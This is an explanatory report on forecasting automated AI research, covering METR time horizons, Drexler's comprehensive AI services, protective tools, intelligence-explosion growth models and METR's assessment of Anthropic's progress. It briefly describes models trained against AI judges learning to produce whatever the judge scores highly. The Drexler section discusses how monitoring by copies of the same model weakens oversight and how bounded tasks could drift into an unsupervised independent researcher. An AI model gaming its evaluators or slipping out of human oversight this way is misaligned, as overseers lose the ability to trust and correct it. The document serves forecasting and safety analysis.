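Until this year, the AI Futures Project based its forecasts of coding automation on METR's time horizons. To calculate them, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a curve for each model that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task. If a task takes people time *t* and the model's horizon is *h*, such a curve can take the form

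1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%. If β is 1, the chance is 80% on tasks a quarter as long as the horizon, and 20% on tasks four times as long.

METR (2026) acknowledged in January that relatively few tasks in its suite still challenged the latest models. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few very long tasks to test it on, and had often guessed how long these would take a person.

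METR's update of 20 November added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On the coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

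If that rate continued, the horizon would reach a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) around September 2027, and a year of work (2,000 hours) around October 2028. The 27 hours are not directly comparable with the 12 hours from March, because the two numbers come from different sets of tasks and the earlier one was very uncertain. Comparing them directly would imply barely more than one doubling in nine months.

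The models did worse on tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may not last.

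METR estimated how long each task takes humans by averaging the successful attempts, and treated the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in these times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

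One possible bias could affect the doubling time as well. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled testers, those testers would have finished faster than typical engineers, and the longest tasks would look shorter than they are. The estimated horizons of the best models would then be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the estimate.

Doubling the horizon also does not always represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm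 of human time, which makes the recent gains more impressive than the earlier ones.

A bigger doubt is whether success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data from inside OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. Epoch AI's tests also suggest ordinary work is harder. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's daily work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on the index.

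Naam's ratios probably overstate the gap. Some tasks that staff give an agent may be impossible as stated, and if more than a fifth are, no system could succeed 80% of the time. Anthropic, which has published less detailed data, may also be further ahead. But even if the gap were a third as large, a 27-hour horizon would be a poor guide to what a researcher can delegate without supervision.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead of the AI Futures Project wrote in August that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or even whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to forecast the Automated Coder from how much AI speeds up software engineers' work.

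### Why checkable work comes first

The way companies train AI would by itself produce much of this order. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. This works best when scoring is cheap, quick and accurate. For example, a computer can run tests on a piece of code in seconds, or check the model's answer to a mathematical problem by comparing it with the known answer.

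Research decisions give an AI much less feedback to learn from than coding does. If testing some code takes one minute, an AI can try, check and try again more than 43,000 times in 30 days. If it has to choose experiments that each take a day, it gets 30 results in that time. If it has to choose a research direction that takes a year to show results, it gets none. A company can run many attempts at once, but each experiment takes computing power away from other work.

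A slow result is also harder to interpret. When a program fails its tests, the fault is somewhere in the program, but a year of research can lead nowhere because the idea was bad, because the team carried it out badly, or because the experiment was slightly too small.

The record of AI progress fits this explanation. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on a fourth, which tested models without external tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. Epoch had only about a year of earlier data for that comparison, so it is weak evidence on its own. METR's results also fit the explanation, since models did well where a computer could check the answer and badly where researchers had to judge the work.

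Task difficulty may also explain which systems come first. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, an essay written when GPT-4 was a leading model, argues that small differences in skill compound on complex projects. A weaker programmer whose plan has twice as many steps, and who takes twice as long over each, needs four times as long. With several levels of planning, the difference grows much larger. The essay therefore predicted that AI would take on engineering tasks in order of difficulty, with complex and novel ones coming last and having the largest effect.

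The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If choosing research problems is simply harder than writing code, models should become able to do it as the present trend continues. If the main obstacle is a lack of quick feedback, the horizon on checkable tasks could keep doubling while judgment lags far behind. Both probably play a part, and people who think feedback matters more should put less weight on a horizon of 27 hours, or even 270.

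Companies have ways around the lack of feedback. Toner and colleagues report that developers already use AI models instead of people to judge other models' outputs at massive scale. This provides a quick score for almost any task, but the model being trained learns to produce whatever the judging model scores highly, and those scores may be unreliable. A company could also train a model to predict the results of experiments the company has already run, since those results are known. This might teach the model to choose experiments well, but probably not to recognise an important problem that nobody has worked on yet.

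### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that many separate systems, each performing a bounded task, could carry out AI research without a single artificial scientist working on its own improvement. He called this model comprehensive AI services. One system might search for better training methods, another might generate data, and another might test the results. Improvement would come from the whole network of developers and tools.

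Drexler argues that AI research consists of tasks, which AI can automate one at a time. Any technique that would let an AI improve itself would also be useful to developers as an ordinary tool, and they could use it before anyone had built an independent agent around it. AI services would therefore speed up research before self-improving agents could. By the time self-modifying agents were easy to build, services at the level of superintelligence would already exist, and the agents would add little.

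Drexler used language translation as an example of a service that could become superintelligent and remain safe. A translation system may know a great deal about the world, but its task ends when it has translated the text. Services could also develop new services, so a collection of bounded systems could in time cover every task that people want done. People would guide and monitor this process from outside the central research loop, so it could run quickly without their approval at each step.

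If Drexler is right, an intelligence explosion could happen without any AI that has plans of its own. The process would also be easier to inspect, because developers could test each service against its task and have competing services look for each other's mistakes. Drexler still saw dangers, because services could help malicious people and make it easier to build the independent agents that the model does not require.

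The way AI research is done today supports part of this. Automation has come piece by piece, and people still connect the pieces. OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once, giving them well-defined tasks. But most of these agents are general models rather than the specialised tools that the word "service" suggests. The same model can write a program, run an experiment and summarise the result, and companies are training such models to work for longer without help.

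A general agent has a practical advantage over a set of narrow services. Choosing the next experiment depends on knowing how the last one went, what went wrong in the code and what the project is for. A person has to carry that knowledge from one narrow service to the next, while a general agent that does all the work already has it. As agents get faster, waiting for a person to connect the steps will take up a larger share of the time, so companies will be tempted to hand over longer stretches of work. A series of bounded tasks could then gradually turn into one open-ended task without anyone having decided to build an independent researcher.

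General models also weaken the checks that Drexler hoped for. A different system reviewing the code may make different mistakes from the system that wrote it, but a copy of the same model may miss exactly what the writer missed. Companies could keep some of the benefit of different systems by using separately developed models for building and checking, even if both are general.

### Whether protective tools come in time

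AI progress creates dangers, but it can also produce tools against them. AI could help test other AI systems, repair insecure software, forecast the effects of a policy or check that rival countries are keeping an agreement. How much these tools help depends on whether people have them before the dangers they are meant to counter.

Second Thoughts predicted that much of the critical safety work would happen while AI modestly exceeds people at most tasks. People could then use AI for safety research and practise managing systems that are in some ways smarter than themselves, perhaps learning from a few serious but recoverable failures. The essay predicted that this period would last years, if not decades, but it could be much shorter under the AI Futures Project's latest forecasts. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, partly because they think companies are not on track to align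 a Superhuman AI Researcher.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) argues for deliberately speeding up protective tools, especially those that help people understand what is coming, those that help groups cooperate, and those aimed at particular risks, such as automated research on AI safety. General progress in AI will make many of these tools possible, but people have some control over when each one becomes good enough to use. They can collect relevant training data, build software around existing models, devote more computing power to these uses and make it easier for institutions to adopt the tools. When progress is rapid, even a gain of a few months could mean that a protective tool is ready before the danger it addresses arrives.

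Suppose a protective tool becomes possible when the best models have a time horizon of 27 hours, and the danger it guards against becomes possible at 216 hours, three doublings later. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the gap is about 11 months. If people need 14 months to build the tool, test it and put it into use, the danger arrives first. If early preparation cuts this to eight months, the tool arrives first. But if AI progress then becomes twice as fast, the gap shrinks to about five and a half months, and even eight months is too long unless AI also speeds up the tool's adoption.

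The main objection is that the same general ability makes AI both useful and dangerous. An AI that finds security flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. An AI that can do safety research can probably also make AI more capable. OpenAI makes the converse claim, that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. On this view, trying to speed up only the good uses will mostly speed up all uses.

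The objection is right about when a tool first becomes possible, but much of the delay in using it comes afterwards. A company can change who uses a new model first, without making it more capable, by giving it to defenders before everyone else. An agency can do the same by preparing its data and procedures in advance, so that it can start using a new model within weeks. Such work matters most for tools with few paying customers, such as those for checking an arms agreement, and less for coding agents, which businesses already have good reasons to buy.

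The objection is harder to answer for tools that need good judgment. Training on checkable outcomes is likely to produce these tools late. METR's results already show the problem, because models could not design a useful test of AI, and such a test is itself a protective tool. Developers could train models on many examples of good and bad safety research, but if this worked, it might also give AI the research taste it still lacks and remove one of the last obstacles to fully automating AI research. Companies could reserve such a model for safety work, but they would have a strong incentive to use it for everything else too. Tools for repairing software or screening orders of dangerous biological material carry less of this risk, since developers can improve them without teaching an AI which research problems are worth solving.

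## How AI that improves AI can accelerate

When AI does research on AI, each improvement adds research labour but also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas are usually harder to find. If the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty, progress could keep accelerating without new chips or staff. Researchers call this a software intelligence explosion.

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) imagine an AI that writes one research paper a month. The first two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, progress slows down, because two copies need three months to write six papers and four copies need four and a half months to write 18. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes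 a month and a half, and each later one takes three quarters as long as the one before it. Since each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce, progress accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the standard equation for this in 1995, to describe how research raises productivity across an economy. Applied to AI, it is

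progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, *L* is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. *A* is easiest to think of as efficiency. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability.

The exponent λ describes duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because some of them do the same work or have to wait for each other. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If β is 1, doubling *A* halves the growth rate unless research labour increases to make up for it.

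As long as people do the research, *L* grows only when companies hire. Once AI does all of it, the available labour is the computing power *C* multiplied by the efficiency with which AI uses it, so *L* = *C* × *A*. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 20 million AI researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as current models.

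Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With *C* fixed, the growth rate rises as *A* rises if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the ratio *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, stays exponential if *r* is 1, and slows down if *r* is below 1.

Researchers can estimate the ratio from the period when people still did the research. If research labour grows at a steady rate for long enough, the model implies that *A* grows *r* times as fast. So if labour doubled every year and software efficiency doubled every eight months, *r* would be 1.5. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) instead uses *r* for the whole exponent on *A* in the equation for progress, 1 + λ − β. This exponent and λ/β cross 1 at the same point but otherwise differ.

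### A worked example

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes six months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| Doubling | *r* = 1.5 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second | 4.2 months | 6 months | 7.4 months |
| Third | 3 months | 6 months | 9.1 months |
| Fourth | 2.1 months | 6 months | 11.2 months |
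| Fifth | 1.5 months | 6 months | 13.8 months |
| Total for five | 17 months | 30 months | 47 months |

At *r* = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 6/(1 − 0.71) months, or a little over 20, so efficiency in the model becomes infinite before the end of the second year. At *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last, and progress gradually slows.

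The pace depends on λ and β as well as *r*. With β at 1, an *r* of 1.5 means that λ is also 1.5, so two researchers working side by side would achieve more than twice as much as one, the opposite of duplicating effort. Ord's version of the model rules this out by keeping λ at 1 or below. If λ is 1 and *r* is still 1.5, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last, and the total comes to 29 months. With λ at 1 and *r* at 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last.

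Progress could still be too fast to manage if *r* is below 1. Eth and Davidson imagine that the first doubling of software after full automation takes one month, because the AI workforce is much larger than the human one. Even at *r* = 0.7, software would then improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year. They say this is very roughly the current yearly gain from better software, better chips and higher spending combined, but the AI being improved could already do all AI research.

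One can take the accelerating case seriously without believing in infinite efficiency, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does believe in it. The usual view is that the equation might fit well over a wide range and then fail as software approaches some limit. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the research group that also published Eth and Davidson's report, assumes that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 factors of ten before reaching effective limits. Even the low end, a millionfold gain, is about 20 doublings. At *r* = 1.5 in the example, the last ten doublings would take less than three weeks in total, and the twentieth would take about six hours. The equation has no term for the time needed to train and test a new AI system, and it is hard to see how anyone could do both in six hours.

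### Ord's generation time

The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if each small gain immediately helped produce the next. But AI development happens in rounds, and each round has to finish before its results can help with the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, by analogy with population growth and nuclear chain reactions, and shows that it determines whether growth can become infinite in finite time.

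Let *T*ₙ be the length of round *n*, and let Δ*A*ₙ be the gain that it produces. Ord proves that *A* grows without limit in finite time if and only if both of these hold:

- the sum *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite
- the sum Δ*A*₁ + Δ*A*₂ + Δ*A*₃ + … is infinite

If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and their gains have a finite sum. If the gains of all the rounds have a finite sum, *A* can never exceed a fixed limit, however many rounds there are. If the times have a finite sum and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds finish by a certain date, and *A* passes every level by then.

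So for *A* to become infinite in finite time, rounds have to shrink towards zero quickly enough that their total length is finite. Rounds lasting 1 year, ½, ¼ and so on do, as in Chalmers's example of the chip designers, but rounds lasting 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit. Large gains per round cannot make up for this. In Ord's example, a process with these slower-shrinking rounds never becomes infinite in finite time, even though each round multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. A process whose rounds last 1/*n*^1.01 years does, even if round *n* adds only 1/*n*.

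These two examples also show that the theorem is little help in judging danger. If *A* starts at 1, the process that never becomes infinite reaches a 620-digit number in its fourth round, after about two years, while the other process takes about a century to become infinite. Ord's result gives strong reason to doubt any forecast that depends on the model's final vertical climb, but little reason to expect slow progress.

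Three-month training runs would slow this acceleration without stopping it. In the example with *r* = 1.5, the continuous model has infinitely many doublings in a little over 20 months, but at most six three-month rounds can finish in that time. Suppose the AI available at the start of each round does all the research for that round, at the speed given by the growth equation. After six rounds, or 18 months, efficiency has risen about ninefold, compared with 68-fold in the continuous model. But the gain per round keeps increasing, and by the end of the third year efficiency has risen about 48,000-fold. This assumes one round can deliver a gain of any size, though a single training run may well be able to use only so many new ideas.

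If each round instead multiplies *A* by the same amount, a minimum generation time turns the explosion into ordinary, though faster, exponential growth. Ord finds this quite plausible. In the path he describes, progress starts at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain and accelerates while AI shortens the rounds. It settles at a much faster exponential rate once the rounds cannot get any shorter, then levels off as the software approaches its limits.

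Eth and Davidson suggest that companies could shorten the rounds by using part of each efficiency gain to train faster. If efficiency rises 30-fold, for example, a company could train a model with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time. Suppose the first run takes two months. If each run takes 90% as long as the last, all the runs together take less than 20 months, however many there are. If each takes 75% as long, the total is less than eight months. These schedules satisfy Ord's condition on time for as long as companies can keep to them. However, gains used for speed cannot also make the next model more capable, so *r* has to be far enough above 1 to allow both.

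AI could make some improvements without a long training run, by training an existing model further or by rewriting its scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Ord points out that a round of improvement can take seconds for a change of scaffolding, months for pretraining (the long first phase of training), or decades for a new way of printing chips. The quickest rounds improve only a small part of the system, so their gains would probably run out unless the slower parts improved too. Chan and colleagues report that the longest training runs can now take three months or more, but they found no direct evidence on how much such runs would slow automated research. Eth and Davidson quote Davidson's estimate that retraining would make the passage from full automation to superhuman AI take one to three times as long.

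Ord's analysis also limits what anyone can conclude from a speed-up while it is happening. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the next, someone using the standard equation might conclude that it would reach infinity in a finite time. But if the pattern continued, the measure would grow faster than exponentially and still remain finite. The choice of measure also matters, because an infinite time horizon on METR's tasks would mean perfect reliability at that kind of task, which is far from unlimited intelligence. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

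### Diminishing returns

The best-known estimates of *r*, which measures diminishing returns, come from Epoch AI. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) compares growth in software efficiency with growth in research effort in three areas of AI, using the number of published papers as a proxy for effort. Its central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is 1.89, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21. For computer vision it is 1.26, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. Reinforcement learning has the widest interval, at 0.38 to 2.71.

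Chan and colleagues used the central estimates to calculate how fast progress would be after full automation if nothing else slowed it. Averaged across the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with a recent estimate for training efficiency. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress is ten times as fast as at the start, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. As in the worked example, this acceleration depends on λ being well above 1.

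Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are weak. Counting only papers on language models leaves out useful work from other areas, such as the computer vision research that introduced the residual connections used in language models, but including papers from neighbouring areas would add a great deal of irrelevant work. They also had only an average rate of software progress over each period, so they had to assume that the rate was constant.

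Their other method uses data from OpenAI since late 2022 instead of papers. Staff grew at a continuous rate of 0.85 a year and spending on computing power at 1.3, while the efficiency of training language models improved at about 1.1. Computing power made up about two thirds of research spending, so total research input grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an *r* of about 0.96. The two methods therefore give estimates on opposite sides of the threshold for the same kind of AI.

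The true value of *r* could be higher than these estimates. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and they treat a more capable AI as if it were just a larger number of AIs with the same capability as before. Eth and Davidson thought that accounting for each omission could plausibly double *r*, and their best guess, based on several kinds of software, was about 1 to 4. The main reason to think *r* is lower is that researchers' computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so some of the progress credited to their effort may have come from hardware.

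### Computing power for experiments

A software intelligence explosion would multiply research labour while the number of chips stayed the same. If researchers need those chips to test ideas, a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

Ho and Whitfill show how much fixed computing power could matter. Suppose research input is proportional to *K*^(2/3) × *L*^(1/3), where *K* is the computing power for experiments and *L* is labour. If computing power is fixed, doubling labour raises research input by only 26%, and progress accelerates only if *r*/3 > 1. Dividing their estimates of *r* by three gives about 0.6 for language models and 0.4 for the other two areas, so progress would slow down in all three. Eth and Davidson make a smaller correction for fixed hardware, which lowers their estimate from 1–4 to about 0.5–2.

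The size of the correction depends on how easily labour can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. Above 1, a company can make up for a shortage of one by using more of the other. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this elasticity in two ways and got opposite answers. Their estimate was 2.58 (standard error 0.34) when they counted all the computing power used for research, but −0.10 (standard error 0.18), effectively zero, when they counted experiments relative to the size of the largest models.

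These estimates differ because they make different assumptions about whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs to stay informative. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1% as much computing power as the largest training run, and that run takes all of a company's chips for three months. The company can then run at most 100 informative experiments in three months. More efficient software does not raise this limit if the company also uses it to train a more advanced model, because the experiments must grow in proportion. But if small experiments are informative enough, efficiency gains let the company run more of them every year on the same chips.

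There is evidence on both sides of whether limited computing power would slow AI research. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and confirm. But OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Eth and Davidson add that AI researchers with time to spare could check experiments for bugs before running them, stop them as soon as the result was clear, and shift to kinds of work that need fewer chips. Ho and Whitfill propose settling the question by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

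Even a firm limit could leave room for a large speed-up. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a common economic formula in which unlimited AI labour, with computing power fixed, makes software progress about 30 times as fast as today. With equal weights on labour and computing power, the formula is

research input = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, the labour term disappears as *L* grows, which leaves a maximum of 2^(−1/ρ) times the starting value. At ρ = −0.2, where the elasticity of substitution is 0.83, the maximum is 32 times, or a year of progress every 12 days. Economists have also used an elasticity of 0.61 in models of AI, which gives a maximum of only about three times, or a year of progress every four months. Neither would be a self-sustaining explosion, but a government would find it much harder to respond to the faster one.

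### Data

AI also needs data or feedback to learn from. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress, and that people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for a system that already outperforms them. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly replaced such data with reinforcement learning. This approach may also suit AI research, because an agent can change a training method, run it and measure whether the model improved. It is less suited to biology, where experiments give slower and noisier feedback.

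Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the objection that automating the whole economy would take millions of examples of every job, which people might need decades to collect. It answers that this is true of today's algorithms, but that a software intelligence explosion could first produce algorithms that learn from much less data. It concludes that data shortages would slow the explosion but would probably not stop it from accelerating.

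The former policy researcher Tom Reed doubts this. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, he argues that AI would need data to master the process of researching new models in the first place. If so, the better algorithms could not come first. The disagreement is partly about which kind of explosion people mean. To become extremely good at AI research, AI mostly needs data about that research, which AI companies produce every day. Becoming extremely good at everything would also require data about other fields, much of which is in hospitals, factories and offices that those companies do not control. Progress could accelerate inside the laboratory for some time before it reached those fields.

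### Tasks that AI cannot do

The basic model assumes that AI does all the research. Until AI can do that, people still have to do some of it, and their work could slow the rest. If AI does 95% of the tasks, people can concentrate on the other 5%, so each of those tasks gets 20 times as much human attention as before. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, even unlimited AI labour could increase research output only 20-fold.

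The limit is much higher if doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another. An extra thousand well-analysed experiments, for example, might make up for some lack of judgment about which experiments to run. In a model that Tadepalli uses, the maximum increase in research output is

1 / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With α at 0.95 and σ at zero, this gives the same 20-fold limit. With σ at 0.61 it gives more than 2,000. No one has measured σ for AI research, so it is hard to say how much a few stubborn tasks would matter.

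How progress changes over time depends on how fast the share of the work still done by humans shrinks. Chan and colleagues cite work by Davidson, Halperin and others showing that if software and hardware research are both automated fast enough, an intelligence explosion could in principle start before AI can do everything. They found no data on which tasks will be hardest to automate. METR's results on tasks that need judgment suggest that choosing problems could be one of them.

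### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, combines this question with that of diminishing returns. The standard model is flawed because it assumes that research depends only on the total amount of labour. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The assumption would imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Radford, and that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

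Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks per unit of computing power. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same computing power is spread over more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour does not grow.

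Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*. Tadepalli calculates *r* for efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research staff. Efficiency grew at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold, according to an estimate that pools four sources. Staff at the leading companies grew at 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold. The ratio is 1.07, barely above the threshold.

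Capability returns take more steps, because nobody has a full list of research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead, and assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer. The rest of the calculation has these inputs:

- METR's horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous rate of 1.93 a year.
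- Better software accounts for 46% of that growth, and more computing power for the rest.
- Long tasks become rarer in a regular way, so that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. This corresponds to an exponent of 1.31.
- The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61.

Capability returns are then (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93)/((1 − 0.61) × 0.86), or 3.45 when the inputs are rounded less. Tadepalli also ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range that reflects the published evidence.

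| | Main estimate | Median simulation | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges are partly a matter of choice and the data describe past AI development. The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of simulations, and knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. If the other inputs stayed the same, METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months would raise capability returns to about 4.1 but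 leave efficiency returns at 1.07.

The four efficiency sources disagree widely. Falling prices for running open models, adjusted for better hardware, suggest a rate of 1.17 a year, which on its own would put efficiency returns at 1.36. Two estimates of how much computing power it takes to train a model to a fixed standard give 0.99 and 0.92. But when Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs with and without particular innovations, they found that most of the gains since 2012 depended on training at larger scale. The gains that did not depend on scale grew at only 0.09 a year, which would put efficiency returns at about 0.1. A software intelligence explosion holds hardware fixed, so this low figure may be more relevant than its one-sixth weight in the average suggests. However, it measures the efficiency of training AI, and the model requires the efficiency of running AI as input.

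Tadepalli's model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers but leaves out the computing power their experiments need, which makes an explosion look easier. Accounting for that need pushed all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1. Other simplifications make an explosion look harder. The model never lets AI take over research completely, and if AI becomes much better than any person at choosing what to study, the model counts this only as a gain in efficiency on that one task. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, expects superhuman research taste to be a major source of acceleration.

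Tadepalli concludes that governments wanting to slow AI progress could prevent an explosion in the model by keeping efficiency returns at or below 1, however fast capability improves, because both conditions have to hold. At the main estimate, returns would have to fall by only about 6%. But the estimate's interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so a regulator could not tell whether the necessary reduction was zero or 60%. Many efficiency gains also come from ordinary engineering, which would be difficult to restrict. Requiring companies to report how quickly their models are getting cheaper to run would be easier, and it would narrow the uncertainty that matters most in the model.

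## What has been measured inside AI companies

The growth models need numbers that only AI companies have, such as the scores of unreleased models and the computing power used for training. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine some of its data. METR published the results on 5 November, and they are the best outside evidence so far on whether AI is already speeding up its own development.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

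The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

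METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, so Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old pace in a single year. The result depends on how one does the analysis:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
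| AECI, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement of most METR staff on the project | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its scores could be the better guide.

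Another possibility is that one unusually good model caused a single jump in scores. Zinner (2026), in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*, notes that Anthropic's earlier technical reports had suggested this about Mythos Preview, the model the company restricted in April because of its hacking ability. If scores normally rose by 10 points a year and one model added an extra 10 at once, the total gain after one year would be 20 points, the same as if the pace had doubled. After two years, the gain would be 30 points, compared with 40 if the pace had doubled.

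A single year of data is therefore barely enough to distinguish the two, and the unreleased models matter a lot. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone could fit a jump at Mythos Preview followed by ordinary progress, but that the newer internal models keep improving too fast to fit that pattern. Adding recent models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

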